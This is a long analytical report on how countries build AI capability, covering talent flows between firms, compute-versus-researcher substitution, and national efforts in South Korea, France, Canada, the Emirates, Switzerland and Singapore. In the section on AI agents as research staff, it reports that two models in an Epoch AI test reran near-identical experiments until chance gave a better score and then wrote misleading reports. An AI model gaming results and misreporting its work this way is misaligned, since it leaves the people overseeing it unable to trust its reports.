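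The larger change since then may be among companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked people in AI jobs moving between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most took 55.8% of these people in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The data end as the language-model boom began and include anyone whose job title or description contains certain AI terms, so most of these people probably never worked on a frontier model.

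Companies also buy whole teams. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of the start-up Character.AI and rehire its founder Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Amazon's deal for Decart was structured similarly. Universities could not match such an offer, and few governments would try to.

When a researcher moves from Stanford to Google, the number of AI researchers in the United States stays the same, but that researcher gains access to far more chips. This may increase national capability, at least for a few years. A professor in Zurich or Toronto who moves to industry may end up working for a foreign company, even without leaving the city.

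### How well researchers can replace chips

A country with many researchers and few chips would like to know how much the researchers can make up for. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is

output = [a·Kʳ + (1 − a)·Lʳ]^(1/r),

where K is compute, L is the number of researchers and a is the weight of compute. The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). A high elasticity means that a laboratory can easily replace one input with the other. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

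Suppose that both inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5), and that a laboratory with 100 units of each produces an output of 100. Another laboratory has the same 100 units of researchers but only one unit of compute. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r = −1 and the second laboratory's output is

[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1/100)]⁻¹ ≈ 2.

If the elasticity is 2, then r = 0.5 and its output is

[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10]² ≈ 30.

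The elasticity also determines what the poorer laboratory should ask its government for.

| Elasticity | Output with 1 unit of compute, 100 of researchers | After doubling researchers | After doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 57.3 | 32.6 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers couldn't raise output above 2, so training or attracting more of them would achieve almost nothing until the country bought more chips. At an elasticity of 2, training or attracting researchers would work well and extra chips would add little.

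### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.)

Whitfill and Wu measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The more easily a company can replace researchers with chips, the more its compute per researcher will rise when compute gets cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in relative wages went with about 28% more compute per employee. This implies that laboratories can easily replace one with the other.

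They then repeated the calculation with experiments as the input instead of compute. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments near the scale of the latest models rather than a fixed amount of compute. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the frontier model grows to need 100 times as many operations, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. In this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

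The second estimate has a serious weakness. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain, so the −0.10 measures how headcount moved with relative wages. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

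The first estimate, 2.58, is too high if laboratories built larger models for reasons other than prices. Over that decade, chips became cheaper, researchers' pay rose, and laboratories trained larger models. The calculation treats the larger models as a response to the changes in chip prices and pay, but laboratories may have built them because earlier large models had worked well and investors offered more money. The headcounts also include sales and office staff, which could distort the estimate if their share of the workforce changed.

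Research on other industries suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is low. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) combined published estimates of how easily machinery replaces workers and found an average of about 0.3 after correcting for selective publication and weak methods. AI research may be different, because a good researcher can design a small experiment that makes a large one unnecessary.

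The elasticity of substitution between skill and compute probably varies with scale. Moonshot has less compute than its American rivals, yet its best model was only about three months behind the proprietary frontier in early December 2026. Skill can apparently make up for a moderate shortage. It seems much less likely to make up for having 1% of a competitor's chips, since many training problems appear only in large models. The low elasticity is therefore the safer assumption for most small countries.

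### Clusters and changes of employer

Frontier laboratories are also close together. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and Google's headquarters are less than an hour away. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3. When they started the company in 2021, they already had years of experience that they could not have gained from published papers.

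In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Enrico Moretti found that ten cities held 70% of American inventors in computer science. Inventors who moved to a larger cluster went on to produce more patents. Doubling the size of the cluster raised an inventor's output by about 5%, and a tenfold increase raised it by about 17%.

People may move to a large cluster just as their careers take off, so Moretti also looked at a city whose cluster shrank. Kodak, the dominant employer in Rochester, New York, declined as digital cameras replaced film. Rochester inventors at other companies in other fields then became about a fifth less productive than similar inventors elsewhere.

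An advantage of 17% is useful but far too small to explain why some countries have frontier laboratories and others have none. Patents may be a poor guide to AI, though, because they are public and the leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret. Hiring someone who knows those methods may therefore be worth more than it was in the industries Moretti studied.

Local law affects how fast these methods spread. California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has used such contracts in Britain to keep some researchers from working for rivals for up to a year. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four months, so a researcher who has waited a year may know little that competitors haven't already worked out.

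Movement between employers also gives new companies a chance. Li and colleagues identified a core of companies most central to the movement of AI staff. In the United States, 72.6% of the core companies stayed in it from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of job. The leading American companies in 2022 were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. In Europe they were Accenture, Capgemini, Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen, which mostly use AI in consulting and manufacturing. A European engineer who changes jobs is therefore less likely to bring experience of training a very large model.

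### DeepMind in London

Britain has had a leading AI laboratory since 2010, when Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its research group in California, and the combined laboratory now builds the Gemini models. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's models under Google.

Britain benefits from hosting DeepMind's researchers, but Google owns their work. The researchers pay income tax and spend money in Britain, they can work with British universities, and some eventually leave to start companies nearby. Google gets the profits and makes the decisions, including where to put the chips, which products to build and whether to release a model. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without success.

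Blocking the sale of DeepMind would not necessarily have given Britain a frontier developer of its own. DeepMind lost £477 million before tax in 2019, and its parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. No British technology company could easily have covered such losses, let alone paid for the compute that came later. Without the sale, DeepMind would more likely have gone to another foreign buyer or been a much smaller laboratory. The sale probably made DeepMind's success possible, but it also moved control of the results to California.

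Foreign ownership can distort the talent figures too. Li and colleagues assign each company to the region where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and leave out moves between regions. A researcher who left American-owned DeepMind for a British start-up would therefore not appear in their data. Counts based on where people work would place the same researcher in Britain throughout. Britain looks stronger on those counts than in a list of companies that could train a frontier model.

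The British government has some influence over a laboratory in Britain, through employment law or planning permission for data centres, for example. But Google could move much of the work to California if it disagreed badly enough with the government. A British university department would be harder to move, but it doesn't have a frontier model.

### AI agents as research staff

AI models now do some of the research themselves, as agents that write code, run experiments and report the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

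The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, and choosing more suitable tasks would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

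In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day at customer prices, or more than half a million dollars over 220 working days. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The median had been just over $600 in mid-August, a figure Kahn (2026) also reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but a university group would have to pay close to list price.

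Running time is a poor measure of what the agents achieve. OpenAI calculated in September that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day a person worked. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that this figure counts the hours agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful.

OpenAI also asked its researchers how much they would sacrifice to keep the agents. The median answers were 30% of the team's computing power or, alternatively, 40% of the people on it. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 1, these answers imply that compute has a weight of about 0.59 in research output, and that losing the agents would cut that output by about 19%. These estimates rely on researchers' guesses about a hypothetical choice. But they suggest that in late 2026 the agents helped substantially but could not yet replace the staff, and that researchers at a leading laboratory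 would rather lose a given percentage of their colleagues than the same percentage of their compute.

Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI speeds up its work. In October it found no significant acceleration in its progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusual strength to more compute and organisational investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it came from measurements, although the situation could have changed by late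 November.

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a useful method on their own. It asked two models to find a new post-training technique and compared the results with a human-written paper the models had never seen (summarised in Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, or eight chips for 16 days, about what a fairly well-equipped academic might get. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports, so a person would have to check everything they did.

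Epoch AI's test covers one technique and OpenAI's figures cover thousands of smaller tasks, so the two sets of results are fairly consistent. Agents can already do much of the routine work around an experiment, but they are weaker at deciding which experiment is worth running. The scarce people in late 2026 are those who can make that decision and catch a misleading result.

If agents keep improving, their effect on national capability will depend on the same elasticity. Suppose agents multiply the research labour of the two laboratories in the earlier example by ten.

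| Elasticity | Compute | Output with 100 units of labour | Output with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 182 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 266 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 433 |

At the low elasticity, the agents help only the laboratory that already has the chips. At the high elasticity, they help the poorer laboratory proportionally more, and it can then do more than the richer one could without agents. The example favours the poorer laboratory in both cases, because agents also run on chips, and a laboratory with little compute would have to choose between running agents and running their experiments.

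Economists studying this question have so far mostly set out the possibilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists separate possible shortages of human labour, of data, and of compute for experiments, for running agents and for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. It leaves out a possible shortage of compute for experiments. Neither paper provides a new measurement of how well researchers can substitute for chips.

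AI agents that do research cheaply could in principle help a country that has money and electricity but few researchers. But the country would need access to agents as good as those of the leading laboratories, which can use their newest models before anyone else. The AI company Prime Intellect found large gaps between models at every stage of research, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results, and none of its agents produced a fundamentally new method.

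The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled in seven months. If that pace is typical, a laboratory with agents four months behind would have completed about 31% of such tasks in October instead of 46%. The best open-weight models are roughly four months behind, and they are the only ones a country can run on its own chips without permission from an American company.

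## Single countries that tried: South Korea, France, Canada, the Emirates, Switzerland and Singapore

Israel's innovation agency advised against competing to build a frontier model. Six other countries have gone further and released general-purpose language models. South Korea's government runs a knockout contest, mostly between companies. France and Canada have start-ups with private investors. Abu Dhabi pays for state laboratories, Switzerland relied on its public universities, and Singapore mostly adapts models from abroad. None of the six has reached the frontier, though what they lacked varied between countries.

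### The six efforts compared

A developer can train a model from scratch, which means starting with random parameters and paying for all of the pre-training, or it can download someone else's parameters and train them further, for example on text in another language. Adapting a model this way is far cheaper, but most of the model's ability comes from the original, and the developer has to wait for others to publish a better one. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base model behind each open model. Mistral trained the base for Large 3, whereas the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built Infinity-Instruct on Meta's Llama 3.1. The index lists the base of LG's EXAONE as "unspecified", so it doesn't show whether LG trained the model from scratch.

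Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is the best recent measure of distance from the frontier. In October 2026 France's Mistral Large 4 scored 38, the best result from outside the United States and China according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, so any model Artificial Analysis had tested from the other five countries was at least 20 points behind.

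South Korea's scores date from August and can't be compared with October's, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its tests on 4 September. It dropped a science test that the best models had mastered and added harder office tasks, some of them private.

| Model | Builder and source of staff | Compute | Money | Distance from the frontier | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: four contest models, August 2026, from scratch | Two start-ups, SK Telecom and LG; Korean universities and companies | About 768 B200 chips per team | Loan of chips; $3.5 billion proposed for a new project | 31 to 47 points, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 | Two finalists due by February 2027 |
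| France: Mistral Large 4, October 2026, from scratch | Mistral; founders from DeepMind and Meta | 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips for about two months | About €5.8 billion raised since 2023 | 38 points, against 58 | Fourth "Large" model since February 2024 |
| Canada: Command A+, 2026, from scratch | Cohere; founders from Google and the University of Toronto | Not published | About $1.6 billion raised by September 2025 | At least 20 points in October 2026, if tested | Combination with Aleph Alpha |
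| Emirates: Falcon 180B, September 2023, from scratch | State institute; many recruits from abroad | Up to 4,096 A100 chips | State budget, not published | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Smaller Falcon models |
| Emirates: K2 Think, September 2025, adapted from Qwen | State AI university; faculty largely from abroad | Not published | State budget, not published | At least 20 points in October 2026, if tested | K2 Think V2, January 2026, on the university's own base |
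| Switzerland: Apertus 70B, September 2025, from scratch | Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre | Up to 4,096 GH200 chips | Supercomputer cost about 100 million francs | Roughly level with an open model 14 months older | Developers promised updates |
| Singapore: SEA-LION v4, November 2025, adapted from Qwen | AI Singapore, a national programme | About 2 × 10²² operations on top of Alibaba's | Programme of S$70 million | Started from a base seven months old | Fourth generation since 2023 |

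### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a national project in June 2025 to build foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt for particular uses. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry lent chips to the teams, required them to develop their models independently and planned to eliminate some teams at each stage.

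KAIST, the technical university, led one of the ten shortlisted teams, but the ministry gave all five places to teams led by companies. In January 2026 it eliminated two of them, the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had reused an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen in its model, and the ministry ruled that the model was not independent enough. Motif Technologies, a start-up that had missed the first selection, joined the contest as a replacement.

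The four teams then submitted new models for a second evaluation in August. The ministry eliminated Motif, although its model scored highest of the four on the Intelligence Index. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Upstage's entry was Solar Open2, not its Solar Pro 4, which scored 42.

Motif could lead on benchmarks and still be eliminated because of how the points were divided. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, so Motif's lead over any team was at most 4 points, while a team could fall behind by as much as 7.4 points on the other two parts. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and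 applicability. Motif objected and asked for detailed scores, but the other three teams went on to the third stage.

That is a reasonable way to choose a model for Korean businesses, but a poor way to choose a team to build frontier models. Even Motif 3 scored only about 89% of Claude Opus 4.6's 53 points, short of the 95% target, which would have required about 50. Anthropic had released a successor to Opus 4.6 by April, so the gap to the frontier was probably larger.

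### What large companies and KAIST contributed

Large companies brought staff, existing models and customers to the contest. LG had been training its EXAONE models for years, and in July 2025 EXAONE 4.0 ranked 11th in the world on the Intelligence Index, according to asiae.co.kr's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models*. A year later LG's entry had the lowest score of the four. LG's research co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said that the improvement since the first stage might look modest, but that small models alone could not close the gap with global technology companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). SK Telecom also built a bigger model, with 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion.

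The extra parameters did not guarantee a better result. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, less than half as many as SK Telecom's model, and uses only 13 billion of them at a time (Money Today). Its mixture-of-experts design divides parts of the network into many small sections and sends each token through a few of them, so the model can hold a lot of knowledge without using all its parameters for every calculation. Motif grew out of Moreh, a company that makes software for running AI on large groups of chips, so it probably had unusually good engineers for this kind of work.

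KAIST contributes mainly by training people for all these companies. It is the third-largest source of authors in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking, but it has no team of its own in the contest. According to Edaily, Artificial Analysis attributed the growth of Korean AI to domestic talent, public investment and the incentives that the contest created.

### A thousand chips per team

The ministry's chip loan rose from about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second, almost certainly for each team rather than in total. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* reports that training the model took 2 million chip-hours, which would take 768 chips about three and a half months. A quarter of the chips would have taken more than 14 months.

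Solar Open2 has 250 billion parameters but uses 15 billion for each token, and only the parameters in use count towards the arithmetic. Upstage trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, so pre-training took roughly

6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is slightly more computation than training Llama 2 70B took in 2023, and about 1/460 of the estimate for Grok 4. In theory, the chips could have done 15 times as much in 2 million chip-hours. Some of the time probably went on post-training and waiting for data to move between chips. At the unsubsidised price that Israel's innovation agency assumes for start-ups, about $5.60 per chip-hour, the whole run would have cost $11 million.

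Solar Open2 is a remarkable model for that price. Korean teams evidently had the skill to use more compute, but splitting the chips among several teams left each with less.

### South Korea's second programme

In October the ministry conceded much of this point. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, quotes second vice-minister Ryu Je-myung as saying the contest "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated". The ministry had asked the contestants whether it should give them more chips and let them keep competing, or pool everything. They answered that reaching the frontier would take a pooled effort.

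The new project would start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment in exchange for shares. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. Companies must match the government's investment. At Anthropic's rate of spending on compute in early 2026, the public money would last 71 days, and the public and private money together would last less than five months.

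The chip budget works out to about $289,000 per chip, more than seven times what Israel paid per B200. Vera Rubin chips are newer and faster, but the gap is so large that the budget probably also includes buildings, power or several years of operation.

Bidding will be open to companies, consortia and specially created firms, and the ministry hopes that universities and individual researchers will also take leading roles (凤凰网, *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型*, 2026). Parliament votes on the money in December, and the ministry could name the winner in February at the earliest. The two finalists of the old contest can apply but will not join automatically (Jie, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, 2026). A separate fund that combines state and private money plans to invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related industries in 2027 (The Korea Herald, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in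 key AI-related sectors*, 2026).

The contest continues, but its purpose is now to produce models for particular industries. Experts quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) doubt that South Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model if one emerges. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first project was also supposed to reach the frontier, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

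### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. All three had studied at France's *grandes écoles*, small state colleges with very selective entrance exams. Mensch then worked for DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix for Meta, where they helped to build the first Llama model. Both employers had laboratories in Paris. These laboratories gave French researchers experience of training large models, which the founders then used in a French company. Mistral is a counterexample to the common claim that foreign research centres drain a country's talent.

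Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double its previous valuation (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Samsung led the round, and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Luxembourg among the new investors. Mistral calls the round the largest share sale by a European technology company. Across all its rounds, Mistral has raised about a twentieth as much as Anthropic.

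The company used some of its money to buy compute. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The training took about two months, according to 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), which rounds the number of chips to 4,000. If the chips were as fast as B200s and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the run could have taken up to

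3,800 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is perhaps 16 times as many as Solar Open2 needed, but still 28 times fewer than Grok 4, which came out more than a year earlier.

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Its preview ranked 64th of 225 models on the Intelligence Index in early October, level with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models. When Artificial Analysis moved to more private tests at the end of the month, Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 points while the leader stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article written by AI agents. Twelve open models lost between 12 and 16 points, so Mistral's 13-point drop was typical and isn't evidence that it had tuned its model to public questions more than others had.

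Large 4 only tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open on the new index, although Mistral had said its model significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. The best Chinese models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 points (杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). The index tested the preview of Large 4, and Mistral says it had improved the model's coding by the time it published the weights in late October.

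Cybersecurity is Large 4's strongest subject. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Some of its lead exists because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse the task under their companies' rules and so score near zero. The test therefore can't show which model would be best if none refused.

Mistral markets its models on independence as well as performance. Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026) describes the company's pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. Such customers may accept a weaker model, which would let Mistral earn revenue without a frontier model. However, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) calls the high cost of running Large 4 the model's biggest weakness.

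France had the people to start a laboratory, and Mistral has kept releasing competitive models with a fraction of its rivals' money, but it lacks compute and the capital to buy more.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere came out of the Toronto research community that Hinton built. Aidan Gomez co-wrote the transformer paper as an intern at Google, and Nick Frosst worked with Hinton at Google's Toronto laboratory. They founded Cohere with Ivan Zhang in 2019, bringing some of the knowledge that Canada had lost to Google back to a Canadian company.

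In April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's release, Cohere's Command R+ matched the original version of GPT-4 in votes on Arena. Cohere has since concentrated on models that businesses and governments can run on their own servers. Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and needs only two chips to run. Its successor, Command A+, has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token. It is similar in scale to Upstage's Solar Open2, and Upstage included Command A+ among the models it compared with its own.

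This strategy is sensible for a company with Cohere's budget. A bank that wants to search its own documents doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, and it benefits from low running costs. But the strategy gives Cohere little reason to train the largest model it can afford.

In December 2024, Canada's government promised Cohere, a Canadian start-up, up to C$240 million to pay for computing power in a new data centre in Canada run by CoreWeave, an American company. That was a large subsidy for one start-up, but Anthropic now spends as much on compute in about four days.

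Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple research manager, co-founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, and the company was once Germany's main hope for a large language model. In 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, but much of this was research money and future orders rather than equity investment. A year later it had largely given up competing on general models and was selling software that helps companies and public authorities use AI, including other developers' models.

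In 2026 the two companies agreed to combine. Cohere brought current models and a team that trains them. Aleph Alpha brought customers in the German government and industry, and ties to the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and has its own cloud business. The deal gives Cohere a second home market and a European partner with data centres, but it adds little to Cohere's ability to train a frontier model, because Aleph Alpha had already stopped trying to build one.

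Canada mainly lacks capital. It had the right researchers earlier than almost any other country, and one of them founded Cohere there, but Cohere's investors have put in about a hundredth of what Anthropic's have.

### Whether the Emirates could buy a team

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to an experiment in importing talent. It had money and could rent chips, but had few AI researchers of its own. Even in 2025, Zeki counted only 3,090 authors and inventors there, the fewest of the 21 countries in its ranking.

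The Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B in September. It trained the larger model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times as many as for Llama 2 70B. Falcon 180B was the largest open-weight model of its time, and its results fell between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Emirates had therefore come fairly close to the frontier within a few years of setting up the institute.

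Part of the Falcon team came from LightOn, a small company in Paris. Several of these people left soon afterwards. Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow founded Adaptive ML, and Guilherme Penedo, who had led the work on Falcon's training data, joined Hugging Face, where he built another widely used dataset. Abu Dhabi had used its money to bring experienced people together for one project, but it did not keep them.

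Later Falcon models were much smaller. Falcon 2 had 11 billion parameters, and the largest model of the Falcon-H1 family, from May 2025, had 34 billion. The institute trained them on far more text, up to 18 trillion tokens, so the arithmetic for the largest H1 model was about the same as for Falcon 180B:

6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Over roughly the same two years, the institute kept its training runs the same size, while the estimated cost of a frontier training run rose twelvefold from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

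Abu Dhabi's second attempt depends on Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which took its first students in 2021 under Eric Xing, a president it hired from Carnegie Mellon. In September 2025 the university released its best-known model, K2 Think, which it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It claimed that K2 Think rivalled much larger systems, but researchers at ETH Zurich then found that some of the test problems overlapped with the model's training data, and that the published comparisons put rival models at a disadvantage. The university later trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, which K2 Think V2 uses instead of Qwen.

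The university also opened laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley. This may be a better way to spend money on talent than asking everyone to move to the Gulf, but it means that part of the Emirates' capability is in other countries, where the researchers could easily change employer.

Chips are no longer the obvious obstacle for the Emirates. In November 2025 the American government allowed the Abu Dhabi company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, about nine times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. The permission has conditions, and much of the country's new data-centre capacity is for American companies such as OpenAI. The Emirates used money and compute to attract enough foreign talent to build a good model quickly, but on the evidence so far, they haven't built a team that stays together and keeps up.

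### Apertus

Switzerland built its model, Apertus, at public institutions rather than a company. EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Professors, engineers and doctoral students trained both versions from scratch on up to 4,096 of the more than 10,000 GH200 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer.

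The larger model learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Its pre-training took about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

nearly six times as many as Solar Open2. Switzerland evidently had enough chips to train a serious model, which few universities elsewhere could say.

Apertus's 70-billion-parameter base model was about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in its developers' own tests of general knowledge and language, but weaker at mathematics and programming. The Llama model was 14 months older and was not a frontier model even when it came out. Solar Open2 had a smaller training run than Apertus but is almost certainly a much stronger model.

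One reason is that Upstage worked a year later and could use newer methods. Another is the difference in post-training. By 2025 the leading developers were using large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through hard problems step by step, and the first release of Apertus did not include this. It requires a permanent team to build thousands of practice tasks and run the experiments. Such a team is hard to keep at a university, because doctoral students have theses to finish and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have Zurich offices that hire from the same universities.

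The Swiss team also accepted limits that companies usually avoid. It left out websites whose owners objected to AI training, even if they objected after the text had been collected, and it published its data pipeline, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. Other researchers can therefore study Apertus in ways that are impossible with Mistral Large 4, let alone Claude. This may well be more useful to universities than slightly higher benchmark scores.

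Apertus suggests that chips are not the only shortage. Switzerland has the highest density of AI authors and inventors in Zeki's ranking and one of the world's largest public AI computers. But it had no organisation working full-time to turn that talent and computing power into a better model every few months, and no revenue from one model to pay for the next.

### SEA-LION

Singapore first trained models from scratch, then changed its approach. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, released the first two SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models in late 2023. The larger had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens, with a much higher share of Southeast Asian text than American models used. At the end of that year, the government put S$70 million (about $52 million) into a wider programme for regional language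 models.

AI Singapore has built its SEA-LION models on other developers' models since the second generation. It began with Meta's Llama, added Google's Gemma and in November 2025 released a version of SEA-LION v4 based on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Its engineers use continued pre-training, which means they train the published parameters further on new text in languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Burmese. They mix in enough text like the original training data that the model keeps its existing skills, then post-train it to follow instructions in those languages.

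The arithmetic makes the choice easy to understand.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SEA-LION, from scratch | 7 billion | 0.98 trillion | 4.1 × 10²² |
| Qwen3 32B, trained by Alibaba | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Adapting Qwen3 32B for SEA-LION v4 | 32 billion | 0.1 trillion | 1.9 × 10²² |

AI Singapore adapted an Alibaba model that was more than four times as large as its own small model and had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens. The adaptation took less than half the computation used to train the small model. Matching Alibaba's pre-training would have taken 360 times as much computation as the adaptation.

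Building on other companies' models leaves Singapore dependent on them. The new SEA-LION came out seven months after Qwen3, the Alibaba model it is built on, so it started behind whatever Alibaba was working on by then. If Alibaba stopped publishing its weights, AI Singapore would need another supplier. But it has already switched between three, which suggests the risk is manageable while several companies compete to give models away.

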